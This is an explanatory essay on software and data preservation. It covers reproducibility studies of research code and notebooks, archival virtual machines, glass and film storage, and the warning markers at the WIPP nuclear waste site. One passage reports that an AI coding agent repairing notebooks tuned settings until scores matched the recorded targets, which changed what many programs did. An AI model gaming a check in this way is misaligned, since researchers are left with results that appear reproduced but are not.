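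A molecule can take several shapes, and the scripts average the shifts of all of them, giving more weight to shapes with lower energy. The energies are in one set of files and the shifts in another. The scripts paired the files by their position in each list, which worked only if the operating system listed both sets in the same order. Windows 10 did, but on Linux the order depends on local settings.

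Suppose one shape has a weight of 0.9 and a shift of 170, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a shift of 180. The correct average is 0.9 × 170 + 0.1 × 180 = 171. If one list is in reverse order, the script calculates 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 170 = 179.

The real differences were smaller. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives these results for the same calculation:

| Operating system | Result |
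|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16, a version of Linux | 172.4 |

Mavericks and Mojave are both versions of Apple's Mac operating system, so a chemist could have changed the result just by updating a Mac. The value 172.7 doesn't look wrong, and Luo noticed the problem only because he had earlier results to compare it with.

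Philip Williams, who led the research on cyanobacteria, estimated that the fault might have affected 150 to 160 studies. His estimate is close to the 158 studies that had cited the 2014 paper, and is probably too high because some of those studies never used the scripts. Bender quotes one chemist who had cited the paper without using the faulty script. The true number is hard to establish because papers rarely mention the operating system. The Hawaii team corrected the scripts by adding a line that sorts the files and a check that warns the user if they don't match.

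### Researchers who reran their own programs

In 2019 ReScience, a journal for replications of computational research, invited scientists to take the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge. Participants had to find the code behind an article they had published before 2010, run it on modern equipment with as few changes as possible, and see if they got exactly the same results. The organisers warned that finding the code might be the first problem.

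Thirty-five researchers proposed to reproduce 43 articles. By late August 2020 they had written 28 reports, and the journal had accepted 13 of them after peer review. Eleven of the 13 described a successful reproduction.

This success rate is weak evidence about old code in general. The participants were volunteers who chose which of their own programs to try. The biostatistician Karl Broman writes in his blog post *ten year reproducibility challenge* (2020) that he picked a 2003 paper on tuberculosis bacteria partly because its analyses were fairly compact and quick to run. People who couldn't find their code may also have been less likely to submit a report. Even authors had trouble remembering what they had done, and a common lesson was to write better documentation. Broman told *Nature*, as quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Challenge to scientists*, that in 2002 he had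 expected to remember everything forever, but that "you start to forget things within a month."

### Rerunning notebooks by the thousand

Larger studies avoid this selection by having a program rerun all the code it can find. Most of them use Jupyter notebooks, files that contain code, explanatory text and usually the results of the author's last run. By comparing those stored results with the new ones, the studies can detect code that runs without an error but gives a different result, as well as code that stops with an error.

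Pimentel, Murta and colleagues tried to run 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, allowing five minutes for each (*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, 2019). Only 208,323 (24.11%) finished without an error, and 4.03% of the total gave the same results as before. The most common errors came from missing software libraries, the ready-made code that programs rely on, but many notebooks also referred to undefined variables or missing data files.

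The repositories were at most about five years old, so age can't explain all of this. Some notebooks could not have reproduced their results even on the day the author saved them. A notebook is divided into cells, which the user can run in any order and more than once. Suppose the first cell sets a counter to 0, the second adds 1, and the third displays the counter. If the author runs the second cell twice, the notebook stores the answer 2, but anyone who runs each cell once, in order, gets 1. The code and the stored answer are both intact, but the notebook does not fully record how the author got from one to the other.

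The 4.03% figure is also too pessimistic, because the comparison counted trivial differences, such as the date of the run. In a follow-up, the same team ran the cells in other orders, which raised the share of matching notebooks from 4.90% to 15.04%, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tried to run 15,817 notebooks linked to published papers. They were able to install the required libraries for 10,388, and 1,203 of these ran without errors. Of those, 879 produced identical results and 324 produced different ones. Samuel and Mietchen had first run the study in 2021, and they had to fix compatibility problems in their own code before they could repeat it two years later.

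*Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026) used 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. Each notebook trains a model to make predictions, and Kaggle had recorded a score for them. The researchers ran each notebook up to ten times and counted it as reproducible if a statistical test found no difference from the recorded score. If the new score never varied between runs, they allowed a difference of up to 10%. This standard is much looser than identical output, but the researchers could not match the old scores exactly because Kaggle keeps much of its test data secret.

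| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without errors | Gave the original result | Different result, as a share of error-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 | 24% | 4% | 83% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 15,817 | 8% | 6% | 27% |
| Jin and colleagues | 12,106 | 16% | 26% | 30% |

The last column shows the silent failures, though in the first study it includes many harmless differences. In the Kaggle study, more notebooks gave the original result than ran without errors. An error in code that draws a chart, for instance, might not affect the predictions, so a failure that raises an error can be less serious than a silent one.

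Failures that stop the code with an error are still far more common than silent ones in all three studies. They may hide some silent failures, since a notebook that stops at a missing library never reaches a later calculation that would have gone wrong. None of the studies can detect a mistake in the original result. A chemist who reran the faulty scripts on the same Ubuntu machine could get 172.4 again, and the result would count as reproducible.

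### Repairing old code with AI agents

Jin and colleagues also tried to repair the notebooks that failed. They used an AI agent, which is a language model that can run a program, read the result and edit the code. The agent tried to speed up notebooks that took too long and fix those that stopped with an error. If a notebook ran but got the wrong score, the agent adjusted it to bring the score closer to the old one. The agent could make up to 16 attempts, at an average cost of $0.65 per notebook.

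In one notebook, the data sorted land into seven types, numbered 1 to 7. A newer version of a library required the numbers to start at 0, so the notebook failed. The agent renumbered the types 0 to 6, and the notebook ran. Its score was 0.938, compared with 0.875 originally, a difference within the permitted 10%.

The agent made 40.1% of 8,210 failed notebooks reproducible with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 44.9% with GPT-OSS-120b, a model that anyone can download. But when the researchers compared a sample of 368 notebooks before and after the changes, they judged that 71.5% of GPT-5.2's versions still did the same thing as the original, compared with only 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's.

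Nearly half of the versions that behaved differently did so because of the score adjustments. If a library update lowers a score, an agent can find the setting that changed and restore it, or alter other settings until the score happens to be right. Both approaches give the same score, but only the first repairs the original program.

Some repairs are meant only to get the code running, not to recover its result. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) describes using language models to invent data in the right format when a notebook's own data is missing. This shows whether the code can still run, but the output is meaningless. The paper acknowledges that such changes may alter what a notebook means, but treats getting it to run as a necessary first step.

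Other researchers have tested agents on whole scientific findings. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on original data and code, and found that they could reproduce the findings. Materials science proved harder. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), the best of five setups succeeded on 53% of the tasks and the worst on 23%. The agents had trouble judging whether a program's output supported the published claim, even when they had the files they needed. These figures will probably date quickly, as newer models have already replaced those tested.

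### What the remedies depend on

The usual advice is to pin versions, or list the exact version of every library a program uses. Samuel and Mietchen found good evidence that such lists help. Among the notebooks that ran, at least 353 of the 879 with identical results came with a list of required libraries, compared with one of the 324 with different results. Authors who make lists may also be more careful in other ways, but the difference is very large.

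A list of required libraries is useful only while someone still supplies them. Those libraries also need others, which the author may not have listed. Pimentel and colleagues could not install the listed libraries for 63% of the notebooks that had a list. Pinning Python's libraries would not have helped the chemists, because their problem was in the operating system.

It is also hard to reconstruct a list of library versions later. Jin and colleagues tried this by choosing, for each library, the newest version available when the author submitted the notebook. The share of reproducible notebooks fell from 26% to 12%, partly because old and new components did not work together. Because these versions were guessed afterwards, the result does not show that an accurate list made at the time would fail.

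A container avoids most of the guesswork by packaging the program with its libraries and much of the operating system. It is lighter than emulating a whole machine, as the Domesday rescue did, because it uses the core of the host's operating system and normally needs the type of processor it was built for. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) built containers automatically for notebooks from 116 repositories and found that the notebooks ran more reliably in them. But someone has to keep the container. Kaggle runs its notebooks in containers, but it no longer offered those more than two years old, so Jin and colleagues had to guess at old versions.

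Source code can also disappear. When Samuel and Mietchen followed the links in biomedical papers, 122 GitHub repositories were gone. Software Heritage protects against this by archiving publicly available source code. *Nature on the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* (Courtès, 2020) mentions that some participants used it to find their programs, while others turned to floppy disks. Archived source still needs an interpreter and data to run, and Software Heritage could preserve the two-line program without recording whether its author expected 1 or 1.5.

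The author can store an expected output with the code, such as a note that the program should print 1. Anyone who runs it in Python 3 and compares the answers will see that something has changed, even though Python reports no error. This check works even if Python 2 is no longer available. Programmers often write such checks as automatic tests, but Pimentel and colleagues found that only 1.54% of notebooks used a testing library, though most stored some results.

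An expected output covers only the cases the author thought to include. Zadka and van Rossum pointed out that a programmer might test a formula only with decimal numbers. A test of 3.0/2 gives 1.5 in both versions of Python, so it would not reveal that the result of 3/2 had changed. The author also has to decide how large a difference matters. Exact comparison would reject a notebook because it prints today's date, while a 10% tolerance would accept all four of the chemistry results.

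The Kaggle repairs also suggest withholding some expected outputs from whoever repairs the program. An agent that knows the target score can adjust the code until it matches, but it is much less likely to match results it has not seen unless the program works as it used to. Someone still has to examine the repair. In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026), who has long urged researchers to test and document their code, argues that these habits also give coding agents the context they need, but that researchers remain responsible for checking the results.

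## Archives that carry instructions for building their own reader

A stored program is useful only while there is still something to run it on. An archive that can't count on this could store, alongside the data, a description of a computer simple enough for a future reader to recreate. The reader can write a program that imitates the computer instead of building it in hardware, then use that program to run decoding software from the archive.

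Rothenberg's version of emulation also relied on descriptions, but of real computers, which engineers design to be fast and cheap rather than easy to explain. Gladney and Lorie (2003), in *Trustworthy 100-Year Digital Objects*, wrote that they had never seen a complete specification, known to be correct, of a practical computer or of a program longer than a few hundred lines. So they invented a computer that would be easy to specify.

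### The Universal Virtual Computer

Raymond Lorie developed this machine, the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC), at IBM. Gladney and Lorie wanted it for complex files, such as word-processor documents and scientific tables. They thought simpler files did not need it. An archive can store plain text or an uncompressed picture with a short note on what it is. For a line drawing, it can explain the format in English and let the reader write a program.

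For a file of that kind, the archive stores the original data and a decoder, which is a program written for the UVC. It also stores a description of the UVC and an account of what the decoder takes in and gives back. If the file is a compressed photograph, someone in 2105 would proceed as follows:

1. They read the description of the UVC and write an emulator for it.
2. They write a "restore application", which passes data to the emulator and handles the results.
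3. The restore application loads the decoder and the photograph into separate parts of the emulator's memory and starts the decoder.
4. The decoder returns the contents of the photograph piece by piece, with a numbered tag on each piece to identify it.
5. The restore application uses the tags to put the picture on the screen.

The reader writes the UVC emulator only once for each type of computer, and it then works for every file in the archive. To preserve an old program, the archive also stores an emulator of the old computer, written for the UVC. The reader's machine emulates the UVC, which emulates the old computer, which runs the program.

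This arrangement also saves work. Without the UVC, somebody would have to write a separate emulator for each combination of old and new computer, which means 100 emulators for 10 types of each. With the UVC, programmers write 10 emulators of old machines now and 10 emulators of the UVC later, or 20 in all.

Lorie and van Diessen (2005), in *UVC*, published a full specification of the machine, which has 25 instructions. They designed it to be intuitive and ignored speed. A negative number is a number with a separate sign, and the memory consists of single bits not grouped into bytes. The national library of the Netherlands used the UVC to decode JPEG images. Another group later built the UVC on several vintage supercomputers and used the experience to improve the specification.

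### A machine described on one page

Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay thought the UVC was too complicated. They presented an alternative, "The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015", at the programming conference Onward! in 2015. They wanted a description, about a page long, that a future archaeologist could turn into a working machine in "a fun afternoon hack" (quoted in the forum discussion *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing*).

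Chifir is a machine designed to run Smalltalk-72, an early programming system for the Xerox Alto, a 1970s computer. The data would be on a durable disc, engraved as 1s and 0s that a reader can see through a microscope. A short English text on the front explains how to arrange the first group of bits into a black-and-white picture of the page that describes Chifir. The reader builds the machine, loads the remaining bits into its memory and starts it. Those bits contain an emulator of the old system and tools for studying it.

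Chifir has 15 instructions, which Sitaker (2016), in *Designing an archival virtual machine*, lists in full. Each consists of four numbers. The first identifies the operation, and the other three, A, B and C, are addresses in the memory. Some operations ignore one or more of them. These are eight of the 15:

| Number | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Continues from the address stored at A |
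| 2 | Continues from the address stored at A, but only if B holds zero |
| 4 | Copies the number at B to A |
| 7 | Adds the numbers at B and C and stores the sum at A |
| 9 | Multiplies the numbers at B and C and stores the product at A |
| 12 | Stores 1 at A if the number at B is smaller than the number at C, and otherwise stores 0 |
| 14 | Refreshes the screen |
| 15 | Waits for a key and stores its character at A |

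Anyone can execute these instructions with a pencil. Suppose addresses 100 to 103 hold the numbers 7, 500, 501 and 502. Address 501 holds 20 and address 502 holds 22. The 7 means "add", so the machine adds 20 and 22 and stores 42 at address 500. It then moves on four places, to address 104.

Suppose the next instruction is 2, 600, 500, 0. The machine reads address 500, which holds 42, and moves on to address 108. If address 500 had held zero, the machine would have read address 600 to get the location of its next instruction.

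### Attempts to rebuild it

The programmer Kragen Javier Sitaker tested the "afternoon" estimate. In *Bootstrapping instruction set* (Sitaker, 2018), he reports that he wrote the processor in 32 minutes and 71 lines of code, and the screen in another 28 minutes and 40 lines. But as far as he could tell, nobody had released the Smalltalk system for the machine, so he had nothing to run. His own first test program, a single instruction meant to repeat forever, contained a mistake and also revealed one in his machine.

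Contributors to the forum discussion looked for anyone running Smalltalk-72 on Chifir and found nobody. One pointed out that Chifir has a keyboard but no mouse, and that Smalltalk-72 is hardly usable without one. Nguyen and Kay mentioned a slow working version of their development tools, so they had built at least part of the system. There is good evidence that outsiders can rebuild the machine, but none that they can use it to recover Smalltalk-72.

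A hobbyist has since made a puzzle, Cuneiforth, that includes software to run. In the puzzle, archaeologists of the 23rd century find a disc containing Forth, a small programming system. The solver gets a file of bits and a label in English. As in Nguyen and Kay's design, the first bits form a picture. It is 684 dots wide and 512 high, and it describes a machine closely based on Chifir.

*Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0* (2026) describes how one solver extracted the picture, wrote the machine and got Forth running. The solver found the order of the bits within each byte by trial and error. The Enter and Backspace keys worked only after the solver changed the codes they sent. Another programmer published a solution in May 2026, adding keyboard support less than four hours after recording the decoded instructions.

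These tests show that the job is small for a programmer who already knows what a virtual machine is. The solver in the first case had also read about Nguyen and Kay's paper, and someone who finds an archive in the 23rd century might not have.

The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic, has been revived decades after it was written. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's team wrote it in IPL, a language defined by an abstract machine. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) reports that the original code runs on a new interpreter written from the IPL specification, and that it works as its makers described. Rewriting the program's methods in a modern language would have been much easier, but would not have tested the original code. It is encouraging that the specification was still usable, since nobody wrote it for distant readers, but the people who used it still shared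 its writers' language and much of their technical background.

### Film in an Arctic mine

The Norwegian company Piql stores data on 35 mm black-and-white film as patterns of tiny dots. The same reel can also hold ordinary text and diagrams. According to The Broadcast Bridge's *Film preservation for 500 years on film*, Piql puts the source code of its decoder at the start of the reel in readable form, along with the specifications of the file formats. The company says that reading the data would require only a light source, a camera or scanner, and a computer.

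In the 2017 company slides *Superior Write Once for Archival Data Permanence*, Watanabe gave the film a lifetime of 500 years, based on standard ageing tests. Piql has since described it as designed to last more than 1,000 years. Both figures are extrapolations, and neither indicates how long anyone will understand the decoder.

GitHub's Arctic Code Vault uses this film. On 2 February 2020, GitHub took a snapshot of the active public code on its site. That July, it deposited the snapshot, 21 terabytes on 186 reels, in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The reels carry a guide in five languages, readable with magnification, that explains what the archive is and how to recover the code. GitHub also planned a "Tech Tree", a readable collection of works on how computers and software are made, in case whoever finds the archive does not have the technology.

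GitHub's vault preserves programs' source code better than their behavior. After decoding the film, a reader would still need the right interpreters and libraries to run the code, as with old research code. GitHub left most large binary files out of the snapshot, and many programs call online services, which film cannot preserve.

Printing the decoder's source code raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the reader must know its programming language. The Norwegian research institute NR and its partners worked on a different approach, described in NR's *Long-term storage of digital information*. They put several readable descriptions of a simple abstract machine on the film and store decoders compiled for that machine beside the data. The reader builds the machine and runs the decoders without having to understand how JPEG or PDF works. The decoders come from existing C programs,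 so supporting a new format takes little effort.

But the decoders are also stored on the film as digital patterns, so the reader must extract them before the machine can run them. *Universal Layout Emulation for Long-Term Database Archival* (2020) describes Olonys, a system that deals with this by putting the starting software on paper. Olonys uses two imaginary machines. The decoders run on the first, which has 23 instructions, and an emulator of the first runs on the second, which is simpler. The reader has to build only the simpler machine, using a seven-page document. Four pages explain the procedure in pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation, and three contain software written out as letters. The reader copies the letters into the machine, which can then decode everything else.

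### Glass and a learned decoder

Glass can hold much more data than film. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a sheet of glass. In February 2026, its researchers reported in *Nature* that they could store 4.8 terabytes, about as much as 42 of GitHub's reels, in a piece 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. The density was 1.59 gigabits per cubic millimetre. They also stored data in borosilicate glass, a cheaper kind used in cookware, with a capacity of about 2 terabytes. They heated marked borosilicate glass to speed up ageing, and extrapolating the results to room temperature suggested that the data could last more than 10,000 years. This estimate doesn't account for breakage.

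Reading the glass takes a camera and a microscope that can focus on one layer at a time. The marks are so close together that neighbouring marks and layers affect each image, so Microsoft uses a neural network, a program that has learned from examples, to work out which symbol each mark represents. Error correction then removes the remaining mistakes. A future reader would therefore need the error-correction scheme and the layout of the data, as well as some way to interpret the images.

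A learned decoder is hard to fit into a short printed description. Its arithmetic is easy to explain, but its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Even a small network with a million one-byte weights would take two million hexadecimal digits to write out. At 3,000 digits a page, that is about 670 pages, compared with the three pages of letters in Olonys.

The decoder network's weights could instead be stored on film, or on glass with larger marks that can be read without a learned decoder. An archive could also print the full contents of one sheet, so that a reader could train a new network on known examples. This would probably be safer, because the new network could adapt to a different microscope.

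### Where the explanations stop

Each of these designs has to end Rothenberg's regress somewhere. Gladney and Lorie end it with English, a simple notation for grammar and a few widely used standards, including ASCII. They acknowledge that there is "no proper starting point for defining any language". Their description of the UVC is a set of ASCII files, so a reader who doesn't know ASCII must first work out which characters the bytes represent.

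Nguyen and Kay avoid this by using a picture. Once the bits are in rows of the right length, the reader sees letters and needs no character code. A wrong length produces a slanted or scrambled picture, so the mistake is easy to notice. But the reader still has to know English to understand both the text and the label that gives the length. GitHub's guide offers some protection because it is in five languages, and a reader who knows one could use it to work out the others, as scholars did with the Rosetta Stone.

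Arithmetic is probably the safest part of the instructions. If a reader misunderstands the word "add", a few worked examples, such as 20 and 22 giving 42, will correct the mistake. This is one reason NR addresses its descriptions to future programmers and mathematicians, though it assumes that such people will exist. All these designs except GitHub's Tech Tree are for a society that has computers and has forgotten only the details of ours.

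None of the machines shows what the decoded data means. Lorie and van Diessen illustrate the UVC with a program that multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to a chosen number, then multiplies the result by 10. For 4, it returns 240 with the tag 3. Even with a perfect UVC, a reader would have to consult the written documentation to learn that tag 3 marks the final answer. Gladney and Lorie state that their method does not deal with meaning, which Gladney addressed in separate papers.

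### Errors in the description

Even a short description can be wrong. According to the page supplied with Cuneiforth, the machine moves on four places after every instruction except 1 and 2. But the machine also has to move on after instruction 2 if that instruction finds a number other than zero. A machine built exactly as described would repeat the first such instruction forever. The solver spotted the error because the intended behaviour was obvious.

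Gaps in a specification are more dangerous than this kind of slip. The Cuneiforth page doesn't specify what happens when a result is too large. The machine it describes stores numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and 65,536 × 65,536 is one more than that. An implementation that keeps only the last 32 bits stores 0, while one that stops at the maximum stores 4,294,967,295. If the next instruction jumps when it finds zero, the two implementations run different parts of the program, and neither reports an error. Sitaker considers overflow well defined in Chifir, but lists other gaps, including division by zero and addresses beyond the end of memory.

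The UVC has a different weakness. Its registers, where it keeps numbers during a calculation, have unlimited length, which no real computer can provide. Sitaker points out that each builder will choose some limit, so a file that works on the archivist's version could fail on a later one for no visible reason.

The designers' main answer is testing. Nguyen and Kay suggested that the stored system could check the machine when it starts, but Sitaker found no test cases in their specification. Lorie and van Diessen wrote an extensive test program for the UVC. They also recommended running each decoder on every file as it enters the archive and comparing the result with what the original software shows. This comparison is possible only while the original software still works, which is a strong argument for writing the decoder early. Lorie and van Diessen accepted that nobody can check an interactive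 program exhaustively.

Puzzles such as Cuneiforth are a cheap way to test whether a stranger would understand the description, which the designers' own tests don't show. A harder test would use readers who have never seen a related design and cannot look anything up.

### Clocks, mice and networks

A simple machine lacks features that real software needs. Chifir has no clock and no access to storage. It also stops while it waits for a key press, so a game would freeze until the player pressed one. Gladney and Lorie put programs that depend on timing or outside equipment, such as flight simulators, in a separate category and left them for future work. They expected modest extensions to be enough but acknowledged that they had not worked these out.

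A newer design supplies some of the missing devices. Cable (2025) wrote a 366-byte virtual machine that runs Linux and the game Doom, and it won a prize in a contest for obscure C programs. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a given address if the result is zero or negative. The machine also has a screen, a keyboard, a clock and interrupts, which let an outside event pause a running program. Cable estimates that someone could rebuild it in under an hour from instructions on a napkin.

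That estimate seems optimistic. The 366 bytes rely on a modern graphics library to draw on the screen, and a future builder would have to replace it and make all the other devices behave correctly. The machine's simplicity also means more work now, because Cable had to create a compiler for it and adapt Linux to it before there was anything to store. Even then, the stored system can contain a web browser and a web server but not the rest of the web.

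### Whether anyone would pay for it

David Rosenthal, who had argued against preparing for obsolete formats, also rejected this approach. In *Long Tien Nguyen & Alan Kay's "Cuneiform" System* (2016), he argued that it puts all the costs up front, and that hardly anyone will pay them to benefit people in the distant future. As with formats, he would rather spend the money on saving more material. He also thought it unrealistic to fix a thousand years of problems in advance, since nobody knows what most of them will be. He preferred to preserve as much as possible for the next few decades and then reconsider.

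Gladney and Lorie had accepted that preparing a document is an economic decision, and that for simple formats it may be reasonable to leave the work to later readers. They made an exception for computer programs, because a single wrong bit can cause a serious failure and the surrounding material gives few clues for repairing it. They also expected archives to keep copying the files to new media. Rosenthal's objection is therefore strongest against a costly disc that someone buries and forgets. It is weaker against adding a tested decoder and a few pages of description to a collection an archive already maintains, especially if one decoder serves millions of files.

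## Nuclear waste warnings: keeping an instruction understandable for ten thousand years

Rosenthal doubted that anyone would pay to prepare data for readers in the distant future. But American regulations require a message to those readers about nuclear waste, and the experts who designed one for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico were told to ignore the cost. The message is an instruction not to dig there, so it succeeds only if people follow it.

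WIPP lies 26 miles east of Carlsbad, in a layer of salt about 657 metres underground. It holds waste from making nuclear weapons, including tools, gloves and rags contaminated with plutonium. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) contains the experts' proposals, including a draft text that explains the danger. A drill could connect pressurised salt water below the waste with the water above it. The salt water could then carry radioactive material towards the surface and poison drinking water, crops and animals.

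Building a house or farming on the surface would do no harm, but drilling could. A reader who knew only that the place was forbidden would not know this difference, so the reason has to survive along with the instruction.

### Why ten thousand years

The 10,000-year period comes from a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, *Environmental Standards for the Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1985), which limits how much radioactive material may escape from a repository in that time. Site assessors therefore have to estimate the chance that someone will drill into the repository during those years. They are allowed to count on guards and other active controls for only the first 100 years. After that, they have to rely on markers, records and similar measures.

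The waste does not become safe on a particular date. After 10,000 years, about three-quarters of its plutonium-239 will remain, because the half-life is about 24,000 years, and its lead and cadmium will be as poisonous as they are now. Yet one expert team, citing the EPA's rule, drafted an inscription telling readers that the waste will by then be no more hazardous than the ore it came from.

In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period for another planned repository, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. According to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), the court found the period inconsistent with the recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences, which the agency had to follow. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says in *The nuclear waste repository in Finland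 designed to outlast modern civilisation* (Bass and Kwan, 2026) that nuclear waste repositories should stay intact for at least 100,000 years, if not a million.

### Two teams and two designs

Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed WIPP for the government, divided the work between two panels. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the first, in which four teams of four experts imagined who might live near the site and why they might dig. The possibilities included oil drilling, water wells, archaeology and a deep tunnel between two cities.

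The markers panel had 13 members, among them a linguist, two astronomers, several anthropologists and an artist. They visited WIPP in November 1991, split into Team A and Team B, and presented their designs the following January. Both teams built on a scheme by David Givens, an anthropologist on Team B, that sorts messages by complexity. Team A expanded his four levels to five:

| Level | Message | Where Team A would put it |
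|---|---|---|
| I | People made something here | The shape of the earthworks |
| II | It is dangerous | The look of the earthworks, and a short text beside faces that show horror and sickness |
| III | What is here, why, when, where, who and how | A longer text on the same walls |
| IV | A detailed explanation with maps, diagrams and a periodic table | Five stone rooms, four of them buried |
| V | The complete official record | Archives elsewhere |

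A visitor who understands only the simpler levels still learns something, and each part of the site points to more detailed information. Erosion would expose the buried rooms at different times.

Team A recommended huge, jagged banks of earth around an empty centre. It rejected more dramatic designs, including a field of stone spikes and a black slab called the "Black Hole". The study's best-known line, "This place is not a place of honor", comes from a description of what the landscape should convey without language. Team A's draft inscriptions are much plainer. The short one identifies the waste as poisonous and radioactive and tells people not to dig or drill before A.D. 12,000.

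Team B wanted visitors to come to the centre and read. It planned a ring of granite monoliths inside banks 30 feet high, with a granite building in the middle that would hold the most detailed information. The number of monoliths would be a power of two, such as 32, so that someone who found gaps in the ring could work out how many were missing.

The teams disagreed most about whether a landscape can frighten people from any culture. Team A thought that humans share deep responses to certain shapes, and pointed out that Stonehenge and the painted caves of Lascaux still move modern visitors. These examples count against Team A's design as much as for it, because Stonehenge attracts people and the design was meant to keep them away. Team A acknowledged that a frightening site might attract religious gatherings, but thought these were unlikely to lead to deep digging.

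Both teams wanted cheap materials that nobody would steal. But Team B also hoped that later generations would value the monument enough to repair it, and Dieter Ast, a materials scientist on Team A, titled his appendix "Beauty is conserved, ugliness discarded".

### Words, pictures and dates

Team B estimated how much English would survive by assuming that a language keeps 81% of its basic words every thousand years. At that rate, about 12% would remain after ten thousand years (0.81¹⁰). The constant rate is a rough assumption, and according to Team A's report, linguists cannot predict language change at all. Either way, ordinary visitors would not be able to read the text.

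Team A relied on scholars instead. So many books, grammars and dictionaries exist that someone should always be able to read the major languages of the twentieth century, unless a catastrophe destroys scholarship. The team proposed carving the same message in the six languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, so that a reader of one could decipher the others. It also proposed leaving a blank space and asking later readers to add their own language when the existing ones became hard to read.

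The scholars would still need a reason to translate the warning. Thousands of monuments carry inscriptions, and few people would bother to translate another dedication to a forgotten war hero. Team A therefore wanted a site on the scale of the Egyptian pyramids.

Team A trusted pictures less than words, noting that the alchemical symbols of 500 years ago are now harder to look up than the words for the same things. Team B was more optimistic, and put the chance that simple pictures could explain the consequences of digging at over 90% for the first 500 years. One of its proposals shows a person standing, then swallowing something marked with a warning symbol, then lying dead with ribs and skull exposed. A reader who read the scenes in reverse would see the substance revive a dead person, so the designers would also have to make the order clear.

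The date is a problem too, because "A.D. 12,000" means nothing to someone who does not know the calendar. Team B proposed using the stars to mark the date instead. The Earth's axis traces a circle against the sky about every 26,000 years. A long stone ramp at WIPP, aligned to true north and sloping upwards at the angle of the site's latitude, would now point almost directly at Polaris, the North Star. After 10,000 years it would point about midway between Deneb and Vega. An astronomer who understood this movement could work out the site's age from the ramp, as long as the stone had not shifted.

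### What the experts expected

Each team estimated how likely its design was to survive and how likely people were to understand it if it did. The estimates varied with the visitors' technology and their reason for digging. The table gives the estimates for people with roughly today's technology who are drilling for water 10,000 years after the site closes. The last column is the product of the two estimates.

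| Expert | Markers survive | Message understood if they survive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ast, materials science | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Brill, architecture | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Goodenough, anthropology | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| Kaplan, archaeology | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Newmeyer, linguistics | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Sullivan, astronomy | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Team B, joint estimate | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The six experts who designed the system disagreed by a factor of 19 about how likely a driller was to understand it. No experiment can settle the question, and the experts may have judged their own work too generously. Their estimates are better evidence of how uncertain they were than of what will happen.

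For the first 500 years the estimates are much higher and closer together, mostly 90% or more for societies at least as advanced as ours. Two of the futures teams expected the search for oil and gas near WIPP to end within 300 to 500 years. If they were right, the markers would be easiest to understand when drilling was most likely.

Estimates of the chance that a society with less technology than ours would understand the messages after 10,000 years were as low as 1%. Team B worried less about these societies, since people who could not decipher any of the messages would probably also lack the equipment to drill through hundreds of metres of rock.

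### Understanding a warning and obeying it

Sandia had also asked how likely people were to obey a warning they understood, but neither team gave a number. The EPA's rule covers only accidental intrusion and lets assessors assume that people who learn of the danger will stop. Team A concluded that its job ended once the reader understood, because anyone who dug after that would be intruding deliberately. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, but it leaves out much of what could go wrong.

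People can recognise a sign without understanding it. For example, nobody knows what the painter of an ancient cave painting meant by the animals in it, even though anyone can see them. People can also mistake a warning for its opposite. When Team A showed people a hazardous waste symbol that an earlier government panel had proposed, which included a downward arrow, some thought it meant they should dig there.

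Other warnings fail even though people understand them. Team B mentioned health warnings on tobacco, which smokers read and ignore, and the "Danger—750 volts" signs on the tracks of Washington's Metrorail, which attract reckless and suicidal people. Team A pointed to the fierce guardian figures that once protected tombs and now stand in museums. Tomb robbers probably understood the threat, but they also knew the tombs contained treasure.

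A reader also has to believe the warning. Team A rejected messages like "touch one stone and you will die" because sooner or later someone would touch a stone, survive, and ignore everything else. Similarly, it decided against a large radiation symbol because a visitor with a radiation detector would find nothing unusual at the surface. Team B wanted to mark only the area directly above the waste. If the markers covered more ground, someone might drill at the edge, find ordinary rock, and conclude that the warning was false.

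A warning can also become false if people move what it refers to. Team A noted that an advanced society might dig up the whole repository. If that society left the warning stones behind, a later reader could translate every word correctly and still avoid the site, even though it was no longer dangerous.

### Leaving the site unmarked

Two of the four futures teams recommended no marker. They feared that a monument would attract curious visitors to a place that people would otherwise have little reason to disturb. The tomb robberies support this argument, as does both marker teams' hope that a large enough monument would make people investigate.

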